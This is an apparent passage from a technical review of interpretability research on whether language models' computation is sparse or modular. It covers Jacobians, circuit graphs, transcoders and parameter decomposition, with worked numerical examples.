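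Researchers can still calculate Jacobians through attention and gated layers if they don't need them at every step of training. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) calculates the Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B, which has gated MLPs, from the middle of the model to its final block. It averages the Jacobian over 1,000 short prompts and uses the result to divide the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream into 1,536 "live" directions and 768 "quiet" ones. This average can guide the training of SAEs, but it would be a poor test of sparsity. If each prompt uses a few different links, the average includes all of them and so looks less sparse than the computation on any one prompt. The average may also miss a link that is positive on some prompts and negative on others, because the values can cancel.

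### Linear maps of whole models

Another line of work treats the entire model as a single function, from the vectors of the input tokens to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that for any one text, a set of matrices reproduces this function almost exactly:

$$y=\sum_i J_i^{+}x_i.$$

There is one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and Golden calls them together the detached Jacobian.

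The method treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant. For example, many models use the function $\text{Swish}(x)=x\cdot\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x=2$, $\sigma$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing $\sigma$ at 0.881 turns the function into multiplication by 0.881, which gives exactly the same output at $x=2$. Golden also freezes the attention pattern and the factor by which the model rescales the stream. The remaining operations are linear, and standard software can compute their combined matrix.

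The later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in high-precision arithmetic. The method requires no training and works on recent models with gated MLPs, including Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters. The first version went up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The method has therefore been applied to much larger models and newer architectures than Jacobian SAEs have.

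However, the detached Jacobian divides up the output that the model produced, and doesn't measure how the output would change if the input did. With $\sigma$ frozen, the derivative of Swish at 2 is 0.881, but the true derivative is 1.091, because raising $x$ also raises $\sigma$. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, while the frozen version gives 0.088. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian becomes very different even a short distance from the input at which it was calculated.

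An exact match on one input is also easy to achieve, because for any nonzero vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$. Golden's matrices are worth studying because they come from the model's own weights and the gates and attention patterns in use on that input.

Golden's main finding about them is that they have very low rank, which means that a few directions in the input and output account for nearly everything they do. The measure is the stable rank,

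$$R=\frac{\sum_i S_i^2}{S_{\max}^2},$$

where the $S_i$ are the singular values. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The leading directions often make sense. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", they correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge", and to plausible next words, such as "most". The stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer also falls steadily with depth.

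A low stable rank does not imply sparsity. A $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix of ones has rank 1 because it adds up its inputs and copies the total to every output, yet each output depends on all 1,000 inputs. The identity matrix has the highest possible rank, 1,000, and each of its outputs depends on a single input. Rotating the axes can create or destroy sparsity, as it did with the two-by-two matrix, but it never changes the rank. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 can also use many directions. If it has one singular value of 10 and fifty of 1, $R$ is only 1.5, but the matrix uses 51 directions.

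Low rank is more relevant to Simon's prediction that distant modules affect one another only through a few summary quantities. If the Jacobian from one module's latents to another's had low rank, all the local influence between them would pass through a few numbers. Golden's matrices run from whole tokens to the final prediction, so they don't separate one module from another. A model that must produce a single next word may also well have a narrow output however it is organised internally. To test Simon's prediction, we would have to identify the modules first, then measure the rank of the ordinary Jacobian between them on many inputs, and do the same in a random network.

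## Sparsity of circuit graphs

Most researchers who study circuits ask which parts of a model one particular behaviour needs, which is a narrower question than the one SCALAR addresses. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is supposed to be responsible for that behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. To find one, researchers represent the computation as a graph, score its parts and remove those with low scores. If little of the graph is left and the model still shows the behaviour, they call the circuit sparse.

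### Building and pruning a graph

The nodes of a circuit graph can be attention heads and whole MLP layers, single neurons, or the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, each node has an edge to every later node. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges when the nodes are heads and MLP layers.

The researcher then picks a set of prompts and a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Attribution patching or integrated gradients give an estimate of how much each node or edge contributes to $m$. The researcher keeps the $k$ highest-scoring ones, ablates the rest, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

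$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value for the full model, $m(C)$ the value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every node ablated. A faithful circuit has $F$ near 1. If we ablate the circuit and keep everything else, $F$ should be near 0, since otherwise the circuit is missing something that matters.

Take the prompts "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Suppose the model has five nodes with the (invented) activations below, and that

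$$m=1.6A+B+C-D+E-5.8.$$

This gives $m=3$ for the plural prompt and $m=-1$ for the singular one. We ablate a node by setting its activation to its value on the singular prompt. The node's score is this change in activation times the node's slope.

| Node | "The parents" | "The parent" | Slope | Score | $F$ with this node and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
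| B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.95 |
| E | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

If we keep A and B and cut the other three, $m$ is 2.6 and $F$ is 0.9. If we cut A and B instead, $F$ is 0.1. A and B form a decent circuit by the usual standards.

The last column is the curve of faithfulness against size. A behaviour has a sparse circuit if this curve gets close to 1 at a small size and stays there. A single point on the curve is weak evidence of sparsity. The curve here passes 1 at three nodes and then falls because D works against the others, so a circuit can match the model simply by leaving out parts that cancel. An $F$ of 0.9 also doesn't show whether the last tenth needs one more node or ten thousand. And since $F$ compares averages over many prompts, overshooting on some prompts can offset falling short on others.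 Even the whole curve should be compared with another, such as the curve for a different basis or for random circuits of the same size.

### From heads to latents

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), became the standard test case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search for circuits was later automated. A program called ACDC (2023) removes edges one at a time and puts back any whose removal impairs the behaviour too much. Later methods estimate the importance of all edges from gradients, or use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

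Heads and MLP layers are coarse units that each do many things, so Samuel Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits", whose nodes are SAE latents. They also included the SAE's reconstruction error as a node, because otherwise the circuit would omit whatever the SAE fails to capture.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) took this further and drew a separate graph for each prompt. The nodes are the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next word stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the researchers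 had excluded those on which the model was more than 80 percent confident.

Because the replacement model fails to match the original half the time, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes for each prompt, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but only by construction. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they affect the output, but the graph does not show where their values come from.

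With everything frozen, the input to a latent is just the sum of its incoming edges, and the edge from $s$ to $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a fixed weight. The full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

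$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. The measure of how much a pruned graph explains is the share of the input to its important nodes that comes from other nodes in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, this share was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137 and 0.87 with 236. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raised the share by 0.12, but raising it by another 0.13 took 82 more nodes. The default setting gives the graph with 55 nodes, which leaves 30 percent of the input unexplained.

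Some of the sparsity comes from the transcoder, because its training penalises active latents and its design shortens paths. On one prompt about capitals, transcoders trained separately at each layer produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model builds up "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter graph describes it wrongly. They also made the same changes to latents in the replacement model and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

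The frozen attention patterns leave a bigger gap, and a graph can easily be sparse if it omits the hard part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

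### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers trained transcoders and SAEs because they thought circuits of neurons would be too large to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They used four kinds of unfinished sentence that the model has to continue with a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others.

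About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave a faithfulness close to 1. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller. The result depends on measuring activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output as nodes, they needed circuits about 100 times as large. Both sets of coordinates describe the same layer of the same model, so this baseline shows that the neurons are a special basis and that not every set of parts would have given a small circuit.

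The scoring method also matters. With integrated gradients, neurons did somewhat worse than SAE latents, but RelP closed the gap. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, RelP freezes part of each nonlinear step and multiplies each activation's change by its slope. Gated MLPs need a correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For $3\times4=12$, multiplying each factor by its slope gives $3\cdot4+4\cdot3=24$, twice the right total, so RelP halves the slopes. RelP needs one backward pass per prompt, while integrated gradients took ten. The final test of each circuit uses the original model, so these shortcuts affect only the choice of neurons.

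However, the roughly 200 neurons don't fully account for the behaviour. The nodes in this experiment are all MLP neurons, and ablating the other neurons leaves every attention head working, so the circuit also relies on a good deal of computation that isn't counted. Its edges are also much less sparse than its nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 0.8. That is roughly 100 inputs per neuron in a graph of 1,000 neurons, which is a lot for a computation that is supposed to be sparse.

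Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Ameisen's group at Anthropic had found latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin in their own model. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5 percent of the output being explained, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning a group up or down changed the model's answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

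This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the answer, but weaker evidence that the computation is sparse. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because they made sense, and the other 234 also passed the threshold. The same limitation applies to the simplified diagrams of Ameisen and colleagues, who deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams account for.

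### Neurons in disguise

If neurons and transcoder latents give equally small circuits, they may be partly the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) looked for latents that copy a single neuron in 13 public transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a copy if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron.

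In four of Google's Gemma models, copies made up only 4 to 18 percent of all latents, and the share was higher in larger models. But they were active more than ten times as often as other latents, so in late layers they accounted for over half of all activity. They also made up about 40 percent or more of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs. They were much rarer in early layers.

The researchers then compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of the MLP it imitates, using the cosine similarity

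$$\cos(J,J')=\frac{\sum_{ij}J_{ij}J'_{ij}}{\lVert J\rVert\,\lVert J'\rVert}.$$

For Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was also 0.3 using only the latents that copy neurons, but about 0.05 using only the others, so nearly all the agreement comes from the copies. The agreement is also low, since at a cosine of 0.3 even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9 percent of the squared size of the MLP's. A transcoder can evidently reproduce a layer's outputs well while getting most of its local dependencies wrong, so the links between latents may not be the model's own.

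The other latents are also less stable across training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 32,000 latents each from different random starting values, 9,800 latents appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million latents each, 22,000 appeared in both, and slightly fewer than half of these were copies, so training reliably produces some latents that aren't copies of neurons.

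Transcoders still reconstruct the layer's output more accurately, and they are far better at picking out specific two-word phrases. For 76 percent of 1,500 such phrases, the best latent was most active on the phrase itself, while almost no neurons were most active on such a phrase. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that also respond to other things, and the transcoder combined small sets of neurons into cleaner "red" latents. We also shouldn't conclude that neurons are the model's true features, because an MLP's output is a sum of neuron outputs, and copying the most active ones may simply be an easy way to imitate it.

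### One prompt or all prompts

A circuit for one prompt can be small even if the model as a whole is densely connected. Suppose the circuits for 1,000 prompts contain 200 neurons each. They could all contain the same 200, or they could have no overlap and contain 200,000 in total, nearly half the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the sparsity on a single prompt is just activation sparsity, because an inactive latent has no outgoing influence and drops out of the graph.

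The verb circuits do better on this point than the Dallas circuit, because they were found using 300 pairs and also work on new pairs. But all the sentences in a set share one template. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to the other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of heads and MLP layers mostly recur from input to input, while circuits made of neurons mostly don't. This is what we'd expect if large components recur because each does many jobs.

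Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem with latents. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no latent that was active on all of them. They can calculate prompt-independent weights between latents, but found most of these hard to interpret, except in narrow areas such as two-digit addition. Each of their sparse graphs therefore describes the model's computation on a single prompt, and nobody has yet combined many of them into a sparse description of the whole model.

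### What the ablation does to the circuit

In the worked example, node E had the score closest to zero because it was almost equally active on both prompts. Setting E to zero instead lowers $m$ by 4.0, more than setting any other node to zero. Both results are correct, because replacing E's value with the one from the other prompt tests whether E distinguishes "parents" from "parent", while setting it to zero tests whether the model needs E at all. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports one experiment on a real model in which the two methods disagree completely about the same neurons.

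Replacing a circuit's activations with those from another prompt can do more damage than replacing the whole model's. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found this for two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and the effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. The same thing happens in the worked example, where ablating A, B and C lowers $m$ to $-1.5$, but ablating all five nodes lowers it only to $-1$ because D, which counteracts the others, is ablated too. A large drop after ablation is therefore not enough to show that a circuit contains everything the behaviour depends on.

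### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits directly. They first trained a mask that keeps as few edges of GPT-2 small as possible while preserving its performance on IOI. They then trained a second mask with an extra penalty for keeping edges from the first. Each circuit had to work with all other edges set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, each about 4 percent of the total, and both gave the right name every time. They had only 96 edges in common, roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of those sizes would share.

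The search then found 20 such circuits, and one with only three edges. When the researchers removed any one of those three edges from the model, they could still find another good circuit. They conclude that circuits are real and causally relevant, but that none of them should be called *the* mechanism for a task. They think the alternatives coexist in the intact model, unlike the backup heads found in earlier work, which become active only after damage.

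One of their results makes this kind of redundancy harder to believe. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 percent, about what guessing between the two names would give. So either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the second circuit works only when the 30,000 edges outside both circuits are turned off. In the second case, the mask may have created a mechanism that the intact model never uses. Masks can do this even in random networks, as Béna and Goodman warned, and a choice between two names is easy to fit with a mask over 32,500 edges.

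Other evidence for multiple circuits doesn't depend on masks of this size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work that found several circuits reproducing the behaviour without error in networks small enough for every candidate circuit to be checked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a test of every subset of small groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. The test found alternative circuits more often on questions where the model was uncertain than where it was confident. How unique a circuit is seems to vary from case to case, and reporting a single circuit doesn't show whether others exist.

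### Statistical tests

Shi and colleagues proposed hypothesis tests for whether a circuit is good. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other about equally often. Their independence test checks whether the full model's performance on each input still predicts the performance of what is left after the circuit is removed, which it shouldn't if the circuit contained everything relevant. Their minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of cutting an edge from that path. If cutting one of the circuit's own edges has no larger effect, that edge is unnecessary.

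Shi and colleagues tested two circuits that engineers had written by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained networks. The handwritten circuits passed all three tests, but none of the discovered ones passed the equivalence test. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the other two tests, and one for completing documentation in computer code passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three. They could remove about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the year circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness.

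Equivalence is a strict test because a circuit that is always worse than the model fails it, however small the difference. The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. Researchers had clearly found parts of the model that matter, but not the smallest set or everything relevant.

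Passing such tests still doesn't show that the researcher's explanation of a circuit is right. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require each step of an explanation to match the corresponding step in the network, and also require the steps to match when run in sequence. The second requirement matters because small errors build up. If an explanation has 20 steps, each right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 82 percent of the time. They also put confidence intervals on the error rates. By their method, 300 test inputs without a failure are still compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2 percent, which is too high for anyone who wants to rule out rare bad behaviour.

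People who use circuits have a reasonable reply to much of this. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they then test by changing latents in the real model. They also argue that a mechanism can be important without being necessary, since models often run several mechanisms in parallel. In an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the work to biology, where mechanisms also arise without anyone designing them. A biologist can learn a lot from one pathway without claiming it is the only one. These arguments support using circuits to learn what a model is doing on a given prompt, but not using the size of a circuit to measure how sparse the model is.

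### Why a sparse circuit is not a module

Researchers choose the members of a circuit for their effect on one output, so a circuit isn't necessarily a module, which is a group whose members are strongly coupled to one another and weakly coupled to everything else. For example, two hundred neurons that each write directly to the output without affecting one another could form a perfectly faithful circuit.

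A faithful circuit passes a limited version of one test from Simon's theory, since it keeps working when we hold the rest of the network at typical values. But those values usually come from prompts for the same task. On other inputs, the rest of the network might strongly affect the circuit's neurons, and other tasks might depend on those neurons.

A network can have a sparse circuit for every task and still have no modules. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and 50 tasks, and each task uses 100 neurons picked at random. Each task's circuit contains only a tenth of the neurons, but each neuron belongs to five circuits on average, and any two circuits share about ten neurons. Deleting one task's circuit would therefore remove about a tenth of every other task's circuit.

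## Splitting the weights into components

In parameter decomposition, researchers treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for several vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. Circuits, by contrast, consist of parts that researchers chose in advance. If the network needs only a few parameter components on any given input, its computation is sparse in those components. Whether it is also modular depends on how the components affect one another.

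### Three conditions

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the weights and $f(x;\theta)$ the network's output on input $x$. The components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ must first of all sum to the original weights:

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c.$$

The network must also need few of them on any input. Give each component an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that we can remove it without affecting the output. The sum of the importances should be as small as possible while

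$$f\Big(x;\sum_c m_cP_c\Big)\approx f(x;\theta)\quad\text{for all } m_c\in[g_c(x),1].$$

Finally, each component must be simple, which means $\sum_l\text{rank}(P_c^l)$ is small, where $P_c^l$ is the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$. Otherwise the whole network would count as a single component.

The second condition must hold for all combinations of full and partial removals, because components that cancel each other can look unimportant when they are removed together. Suppose we write a weight of 1 as $1+5-5$. Removing both the 5 and the $-5$ leaves the weight at 1, but removing only one of them changes it to $-4$ or 6, so the condition rules out treating both as unimportant.

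### A network with known mechanisms

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions is a good test case because we know what its components should be. In an idealised version, each feature has a direction $w_i$ of length 1, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the network computes

$$h=\sum_i x_iw_i,\qquad y_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot h-0.31).$$

Suppose only the third feature is present, with $x_3=1$. Then $h=w_3$, and the third output is $1-0.31=0.69$. The other outputs are zero because the inner product of $w_3$ with each of its two neighbours is only 0.309, and its inner products with the other two directions are negative.

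We can split the first matrix into its five columns and the second into its five rows, which gives ten rank-one pieces. On this input, four of the columns multiply zeros, so we can remove them. Removing some or all of a neighbour's row lowers that output unit's total input from $-0.001$ to as low as $-0.31$, so the unit stays off. The network therefore needs only the third column and the third row for this input. Pairing each column with its row gives five components, one per feature, which are the true mechanisms.

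The singular value decomposition would miss the five mechanisms. Both matrices have rank two, so it splits each into only two pieces, and nearly every input needs both. To find all five, a method must allow more pieces than the rank of the matrix.

### From attributions to random ablation

Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They estimated the importance of each component from gradients, ran the network again with only the $k$ most important components, and trained the components so that this second run gave the same output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with this method. First, every component needs as much memory as the whole network. Second, the method finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings, and the researcher has to guess $k$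 in advance. Third, gradients often predict poorly what removing something does, which is also a problem in attribution patching.

The stochastic method avoids the memory problem by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

$$W^l\approx\sum_c U_c^l(V_c^l)^{\top}.$$

For a $768\times3{,}072$ matrix, a subcomponent consists of 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. There is no $k$ to choose, because a small trained network predicts the importance of each subcomponent on each input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

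$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, and one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and complete. Training rewards outputs that match the original network's and penalises high importances. Since the random numbers change at every step, training tries out a great many combinations.

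Bushnaq and colleagues report that this method recovered the true mechanisms in all the toy models that Braun's group had used, including one with features in superposition. It also succeeded on two harder models on which the first method had failed. One of them adds an identity matrix between the two steps of a network like the one above. In two dimensions, the identity matrix has rank two, so a single mechanism needs at least two subcomponents, which researchers then have to group. This grouping was easy in the toy models because the researchers already knew the true mechanisms.

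In 2025, Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey used a different method, local loss landscape decomposition. They look for low-rank directions in weight space from which they can rebuild the gradient of the loss on each input, rather than testing components by ablation.

### Worst-case ablation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model and found that random ablation was too lenient. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are unimportant on some input, and half of them push an output up by 0.01 each while the other half push it down by 0.01 each. Random partial ablation typically changes the output by only about 0.09, because most of the pushes cancel. Removing only the 500 that push it down raises it by 5.

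In practice, after training with random ablation alone, the researchers could find ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the model's predictions worse than random. They therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible, and trained the subcomponents to withstand it. Even a correct decomposition can't be expected to resist the adversary completely, because features in superposition always interfere a little and an adversary can exploit this noise. In their evaluations, the adversary has to use the same $r_c$ on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on any one text.

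The other main addition deals with subcomponents that combine two unrelated mechanisms. Two matrices of rank one can have a sum that is also of rank one, and the penalty on importances gives no reason to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty of roughly

$$\sum_c n_c\log_2(1+n_c),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which subcomponent $c$ matters. One subcomponent that matters on 500 tokens costs 4,484, whereas two that matter on 250 each cost 3,986 together, so splitting pays.

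### Results on a small language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are in the 24 attention and MLP matrices that the researchers decomposed. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of them (2.1 percent) had a nonzero importance at each token. A subcomponent consists of at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, which is less than 3 percent of the number of weights in the matrices.

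The table gives the model's prediction error with different parts of its weights, and the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same error.

| Weights used | Error (cross-entropy) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
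| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents sum almost exactly to the weights, so the first condition holds. But with only the subcomponents that matter on each token, the model predicts text only about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder in one layer did about equally well by this measure. The decomposition here covers every layer, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

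The adversary does far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. By the usual convention, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents are therefore very important, and the second condition holds only against random or weak attacks.

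Testing against an adversary also affects how large a circuit needs to be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise it to 0.895, which looks like an extremely sparse circuit. But when the adversary controls the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. The researchers then searched for a set that withstands the adversary and found one with 150 subcomponents, though the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The original six promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small for the same reason.

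In the model's second layer, every query and key subcomponent found by the decomposition also has weights in several attention heads. Removing the interaction between one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them much. An analysis that treated each head as a separate part would have found this function spread across several heads.

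### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on this model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the prediction error less than the transcoders did. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix or layer, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, or active parameters. However, the comparison gave the subcomponents an advantage, because they were trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations.

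The subcomponents lost their advantage when the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output. With 16 latents per layer, the better transcoders raised the error by 0.23, against 0.42 for the subcomponents. But these transcoders had learned from the original model's activations. When each one received activations that the earlier transcoders had altered, transcoders of this type raised the error by 2.9 to 3.5. The subcomponents raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both situations. So transcoders can imitate the model better under their training conditions, but the subcomponents depend much less on those conditions. We would expect this if the subcomponents are parts of the model's own computation.

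### Grouping by description length

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. This definition is closer to sparsity than to modularity. They come closest to testing for modules later, when they combine subcomponents from different matrices into larger components.

They use the principle of minimum description length, which favours the grouping that gives the shortest description of the data. The data are lists of the subcomponents that matter at each token, and a group is active whenever at least one of its members matters. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ has $r_i$ members and is active on $s_i$ tokens, the cost is

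$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\left(\log_2k+\alpha r_i\right).$$

It takes $\log_2k$ bits to name one of $k$ groups, and the second term penalizes how much machinery a reader would have to inspect.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so each name takes 10 bits, and two of the groups have one member each and are active on the same 100 tokens. Describing them separately takes $200(10+\alpha)$ bits. Merging them reduces this to about $100(10+2\alpha)$, which saves 1,000 bits. If they are never active together, the merged group is active on 200 tokens and takes $200(10+2\alpha)$ bits, which is $200\alpha$ more than before. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, chosen at random with a strong preference for those that give the shortest total description. The researchers keep the grouping reached when further merging stops saving bits.

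The number of groups depends heavily on $\alpha$. For two equally frequent subcomponents, merging pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2},$$

where $p$ is the chance that one matters when the other does. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha=1$, it is enough for $p$ to exceed 13 percent. With $\alpha=20$, $p$ has to exceed 75 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

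Some of the groups make sense, such as those for closing brackets, but the researchers rarely used the grouping because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. They also made a rough map of the interactions between subcomponents in the first matrix of each MLP. Two subcomponents interact strongly if they connect to the same neurons and are often strongly active on the same tokens. Many of the strong interactions were either inside groups or between a few subcomponents and nearly all the others. This pattern resembles Simon's economy, with its widely linked consumption subsystem. The second layer had especially many interactions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is faulty.

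This is weak evidence of modules. The cost function groups subcomponents that matter at the same time, whether or not they affect one another. Two subcomponents that matter on almost every token will end up together at practically any $\alpha$, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The map of interactions also counts joint activity, so groups formed by joint activity will tend to stand out on it, and it isn't an independent check. A better check would use only the shared neurons and compare the groups with random groups whose members are active together equally often.

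The grouping also misses mechanisms spread over several tokens, because it counts joint activity only at the same token. For example, the query and key subcomponents of an induction head might never matter at the same token.

### Whether any network would come apart

A penalty on importances favours few active subcomponents in any network, so we need to know how much of the sparsity the method itself creates. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with a simple made-up component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input alone, and one more component that makes everything sum to the original weights. Each input needs only one component, but none of the components reflects how the network works. Random and adversarial ablation rule out this decomposition, because switching on the components made for other inputs would ruin the output.

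The number of subcomponents in use also seems to depend on the network rather than on how many the researcher provides. When Bushnaq and colleagues provided eight times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number provided.

But this doesn't show that training created the sparse structure. The first matrix in the five-feature network splits into its columns because the inputs are sparse, and a random matrix that received one feature at a time would split in the same way. Text is also sparse in this sense, since each position holds one of 50,277 tokens. Some of the sparsity in the language model, especially in its first layer, could therefore come from the data. Comparing the model with an untrained copy would help test this, and Farnik and colleagues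 made that comparison for Jacobians. The runs that Bushnaq and colleagues list include different random seeds, different numbers of subcomponents and a version without the adversary, but no untrained model.

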